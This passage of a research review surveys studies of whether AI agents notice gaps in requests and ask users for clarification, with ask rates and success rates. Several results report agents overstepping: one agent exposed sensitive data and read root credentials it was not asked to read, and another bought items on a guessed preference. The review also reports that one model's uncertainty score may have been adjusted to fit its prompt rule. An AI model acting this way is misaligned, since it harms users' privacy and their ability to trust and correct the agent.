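Su and Cardie then repeated both rounds with Wikipedia passages that a search had retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They also made models less likely to ask for clarification. On ambiguous questions, the share of responses in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and no model's rose.

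Six of the ten models recognized fewer of the ambiguous questions when given the passages. They should have recognized more if they had used the passages to look for other readings. GPT-4o's recognition rate fell from 80.3% to 62.4%, and it also called fewer of the clear questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie conclude that a relevant passage works mainly as a cue that the question has an answer. Once a passage about the 1982 film names an actress, nothing further prompts the model to check which film the user meant. Similarly, a spreadsheet of January-to-March figures could stop the reporting agent from considering the fiscal quarter.

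Not all of this reduction was harmful. Without passages, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. With passages, it asked on 0.5% of the clear questions and 2.4% of the ambiguous ones, so the few requests it still made were better targeted.

### What agents write before they act

An agent that mentions a gap unprompted has noticed it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, looked for such remarks from deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. To learn what real users leave out, they first compared the original and final wordings of 176 queries from three junior researchers. The original wording lacked a limit on scope in 45% of cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

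Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets and gave the questions to three agents without warning them that any might be incomplete. GPT-5.4 mini sorted each response into one of three groups, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' on a sample of 192 responses. The shares below are for questions with all such details removed, and each range covers the three test sets.

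| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Wen and colleagues call the last group "Unaware", but the labels cannot show that an agent was unaware, since it may notice a gap without writing about it. Some of the gaps were also invisible, because a question about fractures with its limits removed reads like a complete question about a broader subject, much as a request for users that leaves out their ages reads like a request for all users.

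Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin disease did no harm, and DR Tulu still scored 100%. But removing "post-tonsillectomy" from a question about a drug that controls bleeding shifted its answer towards bleeding in the lungs and lowered its score from 83% to 42%. When all such details were removed, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test set. Among the agents that cited sources, the citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on a slightly different question.

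In three of the four conditions, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mention a gap when it is serious, and a serious gap lowers the score whatever the agent writes. The result doesn't mean that stating an assumption is harmful.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested agents with a gap that was almost impossible to overlook. They took situations from the middle of tasks in a simulated household, science laboratory and online shop, and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the rest unchanged. The agent could then take its next action or ask the user a question. Five models gave 20,000 responses to 400 such situations. They took an ordinary action in 83% of the responses and asked for information about the task in 15%.

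GPT-5.4 then checked whether the text before each action acknowledged that the task was missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged this before 92% to 96% of its actions, depending on the environment. In the shop, it did so 920 times, and each time it still took an action that depended on what the user wanted. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was not stated. It had already selected grey on a page of curtains, so it assumed the user wanted grey and bought grey curtains.

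These agents noticed the gap and didn't ask, so a better detector would not have helped them. The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. It acknowledged the missing task before only 1% to 3% of its actions, but this is very weak evidence that it failed to notice, because it returned so little reasoning (a median of 106 characters, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek). In the laboratory, where a built-in command displays the task, it requested the missing information in 63% of its responses, so it could evidently detect the gap.

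Whether GPT-5.6 Sol acted or asked seemed to depend on whether recent events suggested a next step. In the household, for example, an agent that has just carried a phone to a closed safe can reasonably open the safe. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 1,037 of 1,040 responses in such situations, and in 101 of 350 when the object or destination was still undecided. The recent events may have worked like the retrieved passages in Su and Cardie's experiment, by suggesting a plausible action. In the shop, however, GPT-5.6 Sol usually acted even when it did not know which option the user wanted (446 of 500 responses).

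### Supplying the missing information

An agent may answer an incomplete request wrongly because information is missing or because it could not have answered the complete request either. *InteractComp* separates these causes by testing search agents with and without the missing information. Experts wrote 210 questions, each with an intended answer and a similar alternative that the wording did not rule out. An agent could find out which one the user meant only by asking. When 17 models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, the best one answered 13.73% of the questions correctly. With the full context, accuracy reached 71.50%.

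The models could therefore find most of the answers once they knew what to look for. Scores also rose sharply when the researchers forced the models to interact, so at least some of the models' questions must have been useful. The researchers attribute the failure to systematic overconfidence rather than weak reasoning, but the scores are better evidence against weak reasoning than for overconfidence. An overconfident model that settled on one answer too early would get the same score as a model that saw both answers but thought a question would be unwelcome. Identifying overconfidence requires measuring the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. The researchers also found that search performance improved sevenfold over 15 months while interaction did not improve, so models do not seem to get better at asking as they get better at searching.

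Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on whole tasks. Each agent attempted 150 tasks in each environment under three conditions: with the full description, with a damaged description and a way to ask, and with the same damaged description but no way to ask. An agent that asked about a missing requirement received the full description. The damage was less obvious than "xxxx". For example, "Put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", and some shopping requests listed two incompatible sizes. The table shows how often two of the five models completed the original task.

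| Model and environment | Full description | Damaged, could ask | Damaged, could not ask | Never asked, though it could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, household | 94.7% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, laboratory | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shop | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, household | 91.3% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, laboratory | 83.3% | 58.7% | 48.0% | 62.7% |
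| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, shop | 40.7% | 24.7% | 28.7% | 100% |

In the household tasks, not asking was sensible because both models could guess what "kettle shelf" meant, so a question would have been over-asking. In the laboratory tasks, the damaged description could lack a rule that the agent had no way to guess. For example, an instruction to choose the red box above 150°C and the green box below it became an instruction to choose "the box" in both cases. With damaged descriptions and no way to ask, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell by 49 percentage points. Being able to ask recovered 17 of those points, although an agent that always asked about the missing rule should have recovered nearly all of them. In 62 laboratory tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with the full description but failed with the damaged one despite being able to ask. It asked no questions in 59 of those tasks.

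Across all five models and three environments, agents asked no questions in 82.2% of the 2,250 tasks where they could have asked about a damaged description. Giving agents a way to ask is not enough to make them ask, but the household results show that not every task without a question was a failure.

An agent may also overlook a damaged instruction because instructions have too little influence on what it does. Liu and colleagues tested this by swapping the task for one that made a previously recorded action unsuitable, then checking whether the model still took that action. Training on examples of completed tasks raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B did so from 2.6% to 42.9% of its responses in household tasks, and the rate in these tasks rose for all seven models they trained. The models also gave less attention weight to the words of the task description as training went on.

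A model trained to heat bread, for example, might go to the microwave when told to cool it, even though it has learned that a microwave doesn't cool food. Letting such a model ask questions would not help it. Liu and colleagues penalized models during training if the old response remained too likely after the task had changed. This raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task by 5 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

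### Signals of uncertainty

Developers can also look for doubt that the agent doesn't mention. The simplest signal is stated confidence, a number the agent writes next to its answer. Another is disagreement between samples, measured by giving the model the same request several times. If four of five runs choose the fiscal quarter, agreement is 0.8.

The same runs also give an entropy, such as 0.72 bits for a four-to-one split or 0.97 bits for a three-to-two split. For longer answers, the calculation should group replies by meaning, since "April to June" and "the fiscal first quarter" are the same answer. A developer can avoid repeated runs by calculating entropy from the probabilities that a model assigns to its words.

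*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) reviews the practical limits of these signals. Most commercial services don't reveal word probabilities, and sampling every step of a long task several times is slow and expensive. Stated confidence requires neither word probabilities nor repeated sampling, but it tends to be too high. Agreement between samples can also mislead. If the reporting agent reads "first quarter" as January to March in all five runs, agreement is perfect and entropy is 0, even though the request is still ambiguous.

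Wen and colleagues propose a signal based on the words an agent uses in its searches. When details were missing, more of these words were absent from the user's question, the agent's earlier searches and the documents it had found. The agent presumably supplied them from what it learned in training, so an increase in such words might reveal that it was filling a gap.

#### Whether disagreement predicts asking

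*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for clarification when their answers vary. In each round of the game, a person describes one of three coloured grids and the model has to pick the right one. Each model first played every round five times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave its most common answer. The model then played again with an instruction to ask for clarification when uncertain. If uncertainty led to asking, the questions should have come in rounds where the five runs had disagreed.

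GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of rounds. Its accuracy in those rounds had been 71%, against 91% overall, so it tended to ask in harder rounds. Disagreement between its runs did little to predict when it would ask, because agreement had averaged 96% in those rounds and 99% overall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in 24% of rounds, where agreement had averaged 87%, against 91% overall. It asked about the easiest grids slightly more often than about the hardest. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never asked. It was right only 53% of the time, but its runs agreed 88% of the time.

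In the rounds where Qwen2.5-VL-72B had asked questions, one of the researchers answered them or, if a question was irrelevant to the choice, gave a clearer description. Only 42% of the questions were relevant. After this help, agreement between the model's runs rose from 87% to 90%, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. The drop is about four rounds out of 116, but it shows that an agent can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

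#### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

A single confidence score can't show what an agent is unsure about. The reporting agent may be sure that "first quarter" means April to June but unsure which of three spreadsheets holds the final figures. Or it may be sure which spreadsheet to open but unsure which quarter the user wants. In the first case it should look more closely at the files, and in the second it should ask the user.

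Matsnev therefore asks the agent for two numbers at every step. Before choosing an action, the agent reports its request uncertainty, on a scale from 0 (the request is fully specified) to 1 (critical details are missing). The second number, action confidence, is its estimate of how likely the chosen action is to help complete the task, as the agent currently understands it. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the prompt requires the agent to ask for clarification.

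He tested this on the household and shopping simulations with five models, after removing details from half of the tasks. The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine precision (of the tasks in which the agent asked, the share that were incomplete) with recall (of the incomplete tasks, the share in which it asked). With two numbers, the average F1 was 0.68 in the household and 0.46 in the shop. With a single confidence score, it was 0.39 and 0.18. Keeping earlier scores in the agent's history raised those figures to 0.50 and 0.21.

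This is a clear improvement over one number, but an agent that asked in every task would have had a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's method only matches that F1 in the household and does worse in the shop. Its decisions to ask or stay silent were right 68% of the time in the household and 49% in the shop, compared with 50% for always asking.

The agents also have different problems that the averages don't show. In the household, 94% of the tasks in which GPT-5.1 asked were incomplete, but it did not ask in about half of the incomplete tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked in 93% of the incomplete tasks but also in many complete ones, and its task success rate was 23%, down from 54% with a single score. In the shop, judging by its published scores, GPT-5.1 asked in 4 of 38 incomplete tasks and 11 of 43 complete ones. Perhaps a request for a shirt seems complete even without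 a colour, while a request with many details seems unclear because it is hard to match to a product.

The score is not a stable measure of doubt. A higher threshold should lead to fewer questions, but GLM-4.7 asked in 64% of the incomplete shopping tasks with a threshold of 0.25 and in 83% with a threshold of 0.5. Either its behaviour varies widely between runs, or it adjusts the score to fit the rule in its prompt.

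Action confidence was unreliable in another way. GPT-5.1's stated confidence was higher than its success rate in every test, by 0.24 to 0.66 on average. Combining the scores from all the steps of a household task seemed to predict failure very well, but Matsnev found that random numbers did about equally well. Failed tasks took more steps, and the formula gave lower scores to longer runs regardless of what the agent had written. Before using such a signal, a developer should therefore check whether it predicts anything that the number of steps does not.

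## Measuring how often agents ask in practice

An agent can recognize that "first quarter" is ambiguous and still never ask the user about it. Depending on the experiment, agents ask in anywhere from none of their runs to nearly all of them. The rate depends on what the request leaves out, whether the harness offers an easy way to ask, and whether anyone replies.

### Runs in which nobody answers

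Huang and colleagues adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and summarizing access logs. They wrote one complete version of each task and six others in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each of the 20 combinations attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs of up to five minutes each. GPT-5.5 marked the runs in which the agent explicitly asked the user for information or permission, and the researchers audited its labels.

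The agents asked in about 14% of the runs with incomplete instructions. The table shows how much this rate depended on what the instructions left out. A run counts as a success if the agent finishes the task and respects its restrictions. With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

| What was unclear | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success with answers | Avoidable failures in which the agent asked |
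|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.7% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 37.0% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 13.2% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7.0% |
| Constraint, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

The last column weights each failed run by how often the same model and harness succeeded on the complete version of the task, so a failure on a task that was too hard even with full information gets little weight. Even when the goal was missing, the agents asked in only 37% of the failures that better information could have prevented.

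When GLM-5.3 ran in Codex with the goal missing, it obeyed the restrictions but left the task unfinished in 112 of 141 runs. It asked a question in 55 of those runs and stopped without asking in the other 57, so an unfinished run does not show that the agent asked.

Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw. Model averages ranged from 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Huang and colleagues compared whole harnesses, so their experiment can't show which feature of NullClaw caused the difference. NullClaw agents also asked about 6 percentage points more often than the others when the instructions were complete, so part of the high rate reflects a general tendency to ask.

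The averages also hide large differences between pairings of model and harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). Developers therefore can't assume that a model's ask rate in one harness will hold in another.

#### What the questions could have recovered

Nobody answered these questions, so the "with answers" success rates in the table are estimates. Each run that contained a question gets the same system's average result on the complete task, and every other run keeps its real result.

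When the goal is missing, this replacement raises success by about 75 percentage points in runs that contain a question. Since 31.8% of runs contain one, overall success rises by 24 points. When a constraint is missing, the replacement raises success by 65 points in runs that contain a question, but only 4.9% of runs do, so overall success rises from 0 to 3.2%. On these assumptions, a question about a missing constraint was nearly as useful as one about a missing goal, but the agents hardly ever asked it.

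The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers everything the request left out, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known this from the start. It also ignores any rule the agent broke before asking, even though an answer can't undo opening a forbidden file. However, the ask rates may be lower than in normal use, because agents might ask more readily in a live conversation. Codex, for example, ran in a non-interactive mode.

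If the estimate is even roughly right, evaluations that leave agents' questions unanswered can rank systems in the wrong order. Codex had a higher observed success rate than NullClaw on incomplete tasks (22.2% against 19.9%). If their questions had been answered, NullClaw would have had the higher rate (an estimated 36.0% against 29.6%), because its agents asked much more often.

### Why a missing restriction prompts few questions

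In one task, the agent has to find three possible times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The complete instructions forbid it to open protected profiles, and the tool that opens them carries a warning that it exposes private information and isn't needed. The version with a missing constraint omits this prohibition, and the tool's description reads "Open the readiness profile for this task." The tool returns data with no error, so the agent can finish the invitation without meeting any obstacle that would make it stop and ask.

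A missing goal does create an obstacle. In another task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. Without the goal, the request only names the file and lists the restrictions, so the agent has to invent a goal or ask for one. GLM-5.3 in Codex failed to take the final action in 71.7% of runs with a missing goal and in 2.9% of runs with a missing constraint. It exposed sensitive data in 95.0% of the missing-constraint runs, compared with 0.7% of runs with complete instructions. When told to create a storage bucket, it succeeded all three times with complete instructions. With the constraint missing, it created the bucket all three times but also read a packet of root credentials each time.

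This test probably exaggerates the problem, because the altered meeting request also told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which suggested opening the profile. The versions with an ambiguous constraint are fairer. In the meeting task, that version still forbade clearly secret material and told the agent to decide whether it needed the profile, so the agent had an obvious reason to ask. Yet across all tasks with an ambiguous constraint, agents asked in only 5.8% of runs and respected the restrictions in only 46.6%.

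Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to begin by stating which data and actions are permitted. A developer could also make the harness block sensitive tools until someone approves their use, which would stop the agent at the point where it should ask.

### Runs in which a simulated user answers

Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, which was a language model given the removed details. The simulated user answered questions about those details and told the agent to use its judgment on everything else. The researchers tested models from late 2025 on 285 altered tasks: 100 that used a variety of software tools, 85 office tasks, and 100 code repairs. The table gives the published ask rates.

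| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Pu and colleagues define these figures as the share of runs in which the agent asked, but their counts give lower shares. In the tool-use tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 167 of 300 runs, which is 56% rather than the published 73%, and GPT-5.2 asked in 280, or 93%. The paper gives GPT-5.2's rate on the office tasks as 87% in one table and 73% in another. The published figures may instead be the share of tasks in which the agent asked in at least one of three runs.

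Even the corrected rates for tool use are several times the 14% that Huang and colleagues found. Differences in the models and in the tests may both explain some of this. Pu and colleagues provided a tool whose only purpose was to ask the user, and its presence suggests that asking is normal. They also chose gaps that tended to matter. In half of the tool-use tasks, agents in earlier trials had consistently failed without the missing detail.

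Answers helped a great deal on those 50 tasks but didn't restore full performance. With three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 14% of them at least once when it couldn't ask, 70% when it could, and all of them when given the original instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every run and still completed only about three quarters, so its remaining failures can't be due mainly to failing to ask. This is further reason to treat the estimates by Huang and colleagues as optimistic, since they assume a full recovery after any question.

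#### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues also measured how much each question helped. They took the increase in success rate when agents could ask questions and divided it by the total number of questions asked. Across all 100 tool-use tasks, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 percentage points. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions, a gain of 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 asked about 480, a gain of 0.07 points per question, so a user would have had to answer more than twice as many questions for the same improvement.

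Used alone, this measure favours agents that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model, 0.24, on the office tasks, where it seldom asked and gained only 4.8 points in total. An agent could score well by asking one excellent question and guessing on every other task. The measure also doesn't account for the user's time, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2's extra questions were worth asking.

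An experiment that changed only how available the user seemed to be shows the effect of extra questions more clearly. Sonnet 4.5 attempted the tool-use tasks with different notes in its instructions. One described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, and another described a supervisor in a live session, waiting to answer. Progress is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passed, and the gain is measured against runs in which it couldn't ask.

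| Note in the instructions | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| User busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent asked 62 more questions with no note than with the executive, and scored 6.6 points higher. It asked another 80 with the supervisor, but gained only 2.3 more points. The average gain per additional question fell from about 0.11 points to about 0.03, so the agent seems to have asked many of its most useful questions first. It also distinguished between tasks to some extent. It asked about once per run when the gap was serious and the supervisor was waiting, and 0.22 times per run when the gap was harmless and the user was the executive.

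Each figure comes from a single set of 300 runs, so the small differences may be noise. But a short note more than doubled the ask rate, so a published rate describes how often a model asks under particular instructions.

#### Asking more and asking in the right places

GPT-5.2 shows how an agent can ask more often without choosing better moments. With its ordinary prompt, it asked in 74% of runs on office tasks where the gap was critical and 58% where it was harmless. When Pu and colleagues had it write and follow an explicit plan, those rates rose to 77% and 88%, and it asked most often on the harmless tasks. There were only 15 harmless tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. A language model that judged the questions in the tool-use tasks also found over-asking in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

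The code repairs show the opposite fault, asking too little. Asking rarely can be reasonable there, since an agent can often work out what a program should do by reading the rest of it. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and completed 79% of the altered tasks whether or not it could ask. But on the 31 tasks with the most serious gaps, it completed 45% without the question tool and 48% with it, compared with 96% with full instructions. On the same tasks, the tool raised GPT-5.2's completion rate from 0% to 71%, so Sonnet 4.5 could evidently have got the answers it needed by asking, but it rarely did.

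### Questions in everyday coding sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, rather than laboratory tasks with gaps that researchers put there. It compared how often the agent asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it, across 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew as goals became more complex. According to a summary of the study reposted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, on the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

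Anthropic measured how often users interrupted Claude Code per turn, where a turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. These rates are low partly because users must approve each action by default, so they have little need to interrupt. An agent can therefore ask more often than users interrupt without asking very often.

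Anthropic also sorted the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The commonest reasons were as follows.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
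| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were for vague or incomplete requests. Asking the user to choose between approaches can also establish what they want, so a broader definition of clarification would cover up to 48% of the stops. Requests for credentials and approval concern access and permission, but Huang and colleagues would count an explicit request for approval as clarification. This is another reason not to compare their 14% with a figure from Claude Code.

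In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrected Claude Code. In some of these cases, Claude Code probably should have asked first, but in others the user may have been correcting a mistake that no question would have prevented.

Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but complex requests also contain more gaps. If they contained three times as many gaps as simple ones and the agent asked twice as often, it would be asking about a smaller share of the gaps. Huang and colleagues could check for this because they had written a complete version of every task. Real sessions have no such version, so nobody knows how many of the 500,000 sessions contained a gap worth asking about.

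Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them to check its work. The data cover one company's models in one product, used overwhelmingly for software, between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarification questions and recommends that other developers do the same, so it has an interest in the result. The study gives good evidence that a widely used agent stops to ask when a user is present, but it doesn't measure whether the agent asks when it should.

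### How often people ask

One possible target for an agent's ask rate is how often people ask. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison between people and a model, using 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader had spoken, GPT-3.5 wrote its own next message based on the conversation so far. GPT-4 then labelled the human and generated messages.

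In one lesson, a student says that she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead tells the student that this is great to hear and that being the leader is a big responsibility.

| Conversations | Human messages that sought clarification | GPT-3.5 messages that sought clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% |
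| English lessons | 3.77% | 0.57% |
| Persuasion | 0.28% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 asked few questions, and rarely at the points where the teacher had asked one. The researchers traced part of the wider shortage of such checks to training on human preferences. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the human figures are still useful. Even teachers and supporters sought clarification in fewer than 4% of their messages, and persuaders almost never did.

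*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares how often language models and humans initiate clarification in logs of real chatbot conversations. Its widely quoted result is that the models were three times less likely to do so, in 2% of their turns compared with 6% for the humans. The humans were the chatbots' users, and a user trying to understand a long answer is in a different position from an assistant trying to understand a request.

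The same study includes a better comparison, conversations in which a person played the assistant. These people also asked for clarification in 2% of turns. By frequency alone, the chatbots were about equal to people in the same role.

Users had far more trouble with the chatbots than with the human assistants. Corrections and restatements of an earlier request made up about 23% of users' turns with the chatbots and 7% with the human assistants. In one set of chatbot logs, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half hour. Problems also tended to persist. Overall, 12% of users' messages corrected or restated something, but this rose to 30% when the message before had done so.

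Instead of asking, the chatbots most often wrote more than the user had requested. They did so in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Writing more can be a sensible way to cover several readings of a request, but the rate of corrections suggests that it often failed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the people who played assistants handled a narrower set of tasks than the chatbots did, and the requests they received may have been clearer. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini assigned them, and even the human annotators at first disagreed about which questions sought clarification and which followed up on an answer. Whether a 2% rate of asking is enough also depends on the assistant.

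People and language models also ask about different things. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential Ambiguity and Clarification Requests*, studied pairs of people playing Minecraft, where one player told the other what to build. The builders hardly ever asked which object an ambiguous phrase referred to, but they often asked when they were unsure about the task. Language models in the builder's role asked more about ambiguous references and less about the task than people did. People may have rarely asked about references because they could place a block and let the other player correct it at once. Mistakes in other work can take longer to correct, since the reader of a quarterly report may not notice for months that it covers the wrong quarter.

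## Choosing what to ask about and when

An agent that is willing to ask can still ask the wrong question or ask too late. The reporting agent might ask for something it could have found in last year's report, or ask about the page layout when it is unclear which quarter the report should cover. It might also ask about the quarter only when the report is nearly finished.

### Looking for the answer first

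A search is worth trying if it has a fair chance of making the question unnecessary. Suppose a search lowers the agent's score by 0.01 and a question lowers it by 0.1, while a correct report adds 1. One more search before asking is then worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, a model of agents that share one person's attention, assumes that each failed search lowers this chance for the next one. If there is an even chance that the company's files explain "first quarter", and each search would find an existing explanation half the time, the chance of success is 25% for the first search and about 17%, 10% and 6% for the next three. The agent should therefore ask after two or three failed searches.

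Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested what happens when agents keep searching. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several steps of web research. The researchers made 463 of these steps ambiguous or factually wrong. At any step, the agent could search, answer, or ask a simulated user, who gave a prepared clue if the question was well aimed.

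In one question, the agent must first identify a game by the studio Pathea that "won an award". Two Pathea games did, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and the user means *Sandrock*. An agent that picks *Portia* can still find a publisher and continue to the next step, so nothing alerts it to the mistake.

The table shows how often agents got past an ambiguous step, averaged over nine models from early 2026. It includes only the 146 ambiguous steps that all nine models reached.

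| What the agent did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Answered after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Answered after more than three searches | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that repeated searching often does worse than guessing, but the difference is under five percentage points, and one of the nine models showed the opposite. Agents probably searched longest at the hardest steps, so the extra searches may not have done any harm. They evidently didn't help much either, because no web page records which game the user had in mind. Asking had a much larger advantage, at least 29 points for every model, though some of that may also reflect which steps the agents chose to ask about.

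Tao and colleagues interpret repeated searching as a sign that the agent has noticed several candidates but doesn't ask about them. That is plausible, but an agent getting poor search results would also search repeatedly. The models differed widely in how often they did this. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and then asked in 55% of the ambiguous steps, and in 16% it searched more than three times and then guessed. For Hunyuan 3.0, those figures were 23% and 53%.

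Agents almost never asked before searching, which was reasonable here. Without a search tool, the accuracy of the best model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, fell from 43.1% to 2.4%. Searching can also reveal that a question is ambiguous. Agents were often better at noticing factual errors, such as an invented nickname for a country, for which searches found no plausible match. They had more trouble when a search produced one satisfactory answer and no sign of another. For example, one question described a city among the top three for beer festivals, which could be Munich on a world ranking or Harbin on a Chinese one.

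Checking what is available before asking can also improve the question. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, includes a task in which the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and every run failed. The agent succeeded when given the original request, which prompted no question. If the agent had checked which years the site covered before asking, it could have offered the user an available option.

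Some developers use an agent's instructions to limit what it can ask. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) allows one short question about what the user intends and forbids questions about data that the agent's tools could retrieve. This is a sensible default, but the agent may not know what its tools can retrieve until it has tried them.

### Choosing between several gaps

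Real requests often lack several things at once. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 500 software issues, which are bug reports or change requests. GPT-4o shortened each issue to a summary that left out details needed to solve it. The researchers then tested three steps separately: noticing that the issue was incomplete, asking useful questions, and using the answers.

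One study tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-v2, all from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, from 2025. In the first step, each agent received either a full issue or a summary and decided whether to ask questions. Under the instructions that encouraged questions most strongly, Sonnet 4 asked questions about 82% of the summaries and 3% of the full issues. Llama hardly distinguished between the two, asking questions about 94% of the summaries and 93% of the full issues, and Qwen never asked any.

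The researchers required agents to ask questions, to test whether they could use the answers. Every model then solved significantly more issues than it had from the summary alone, with a relative gain of up to 74%. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full issue, compared with 54% for Llama. The test doesn't measure what agents would gain in ordinary use, because the prompt told them that the user was holding back helpful details.

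#### Questions the agent could answer itself

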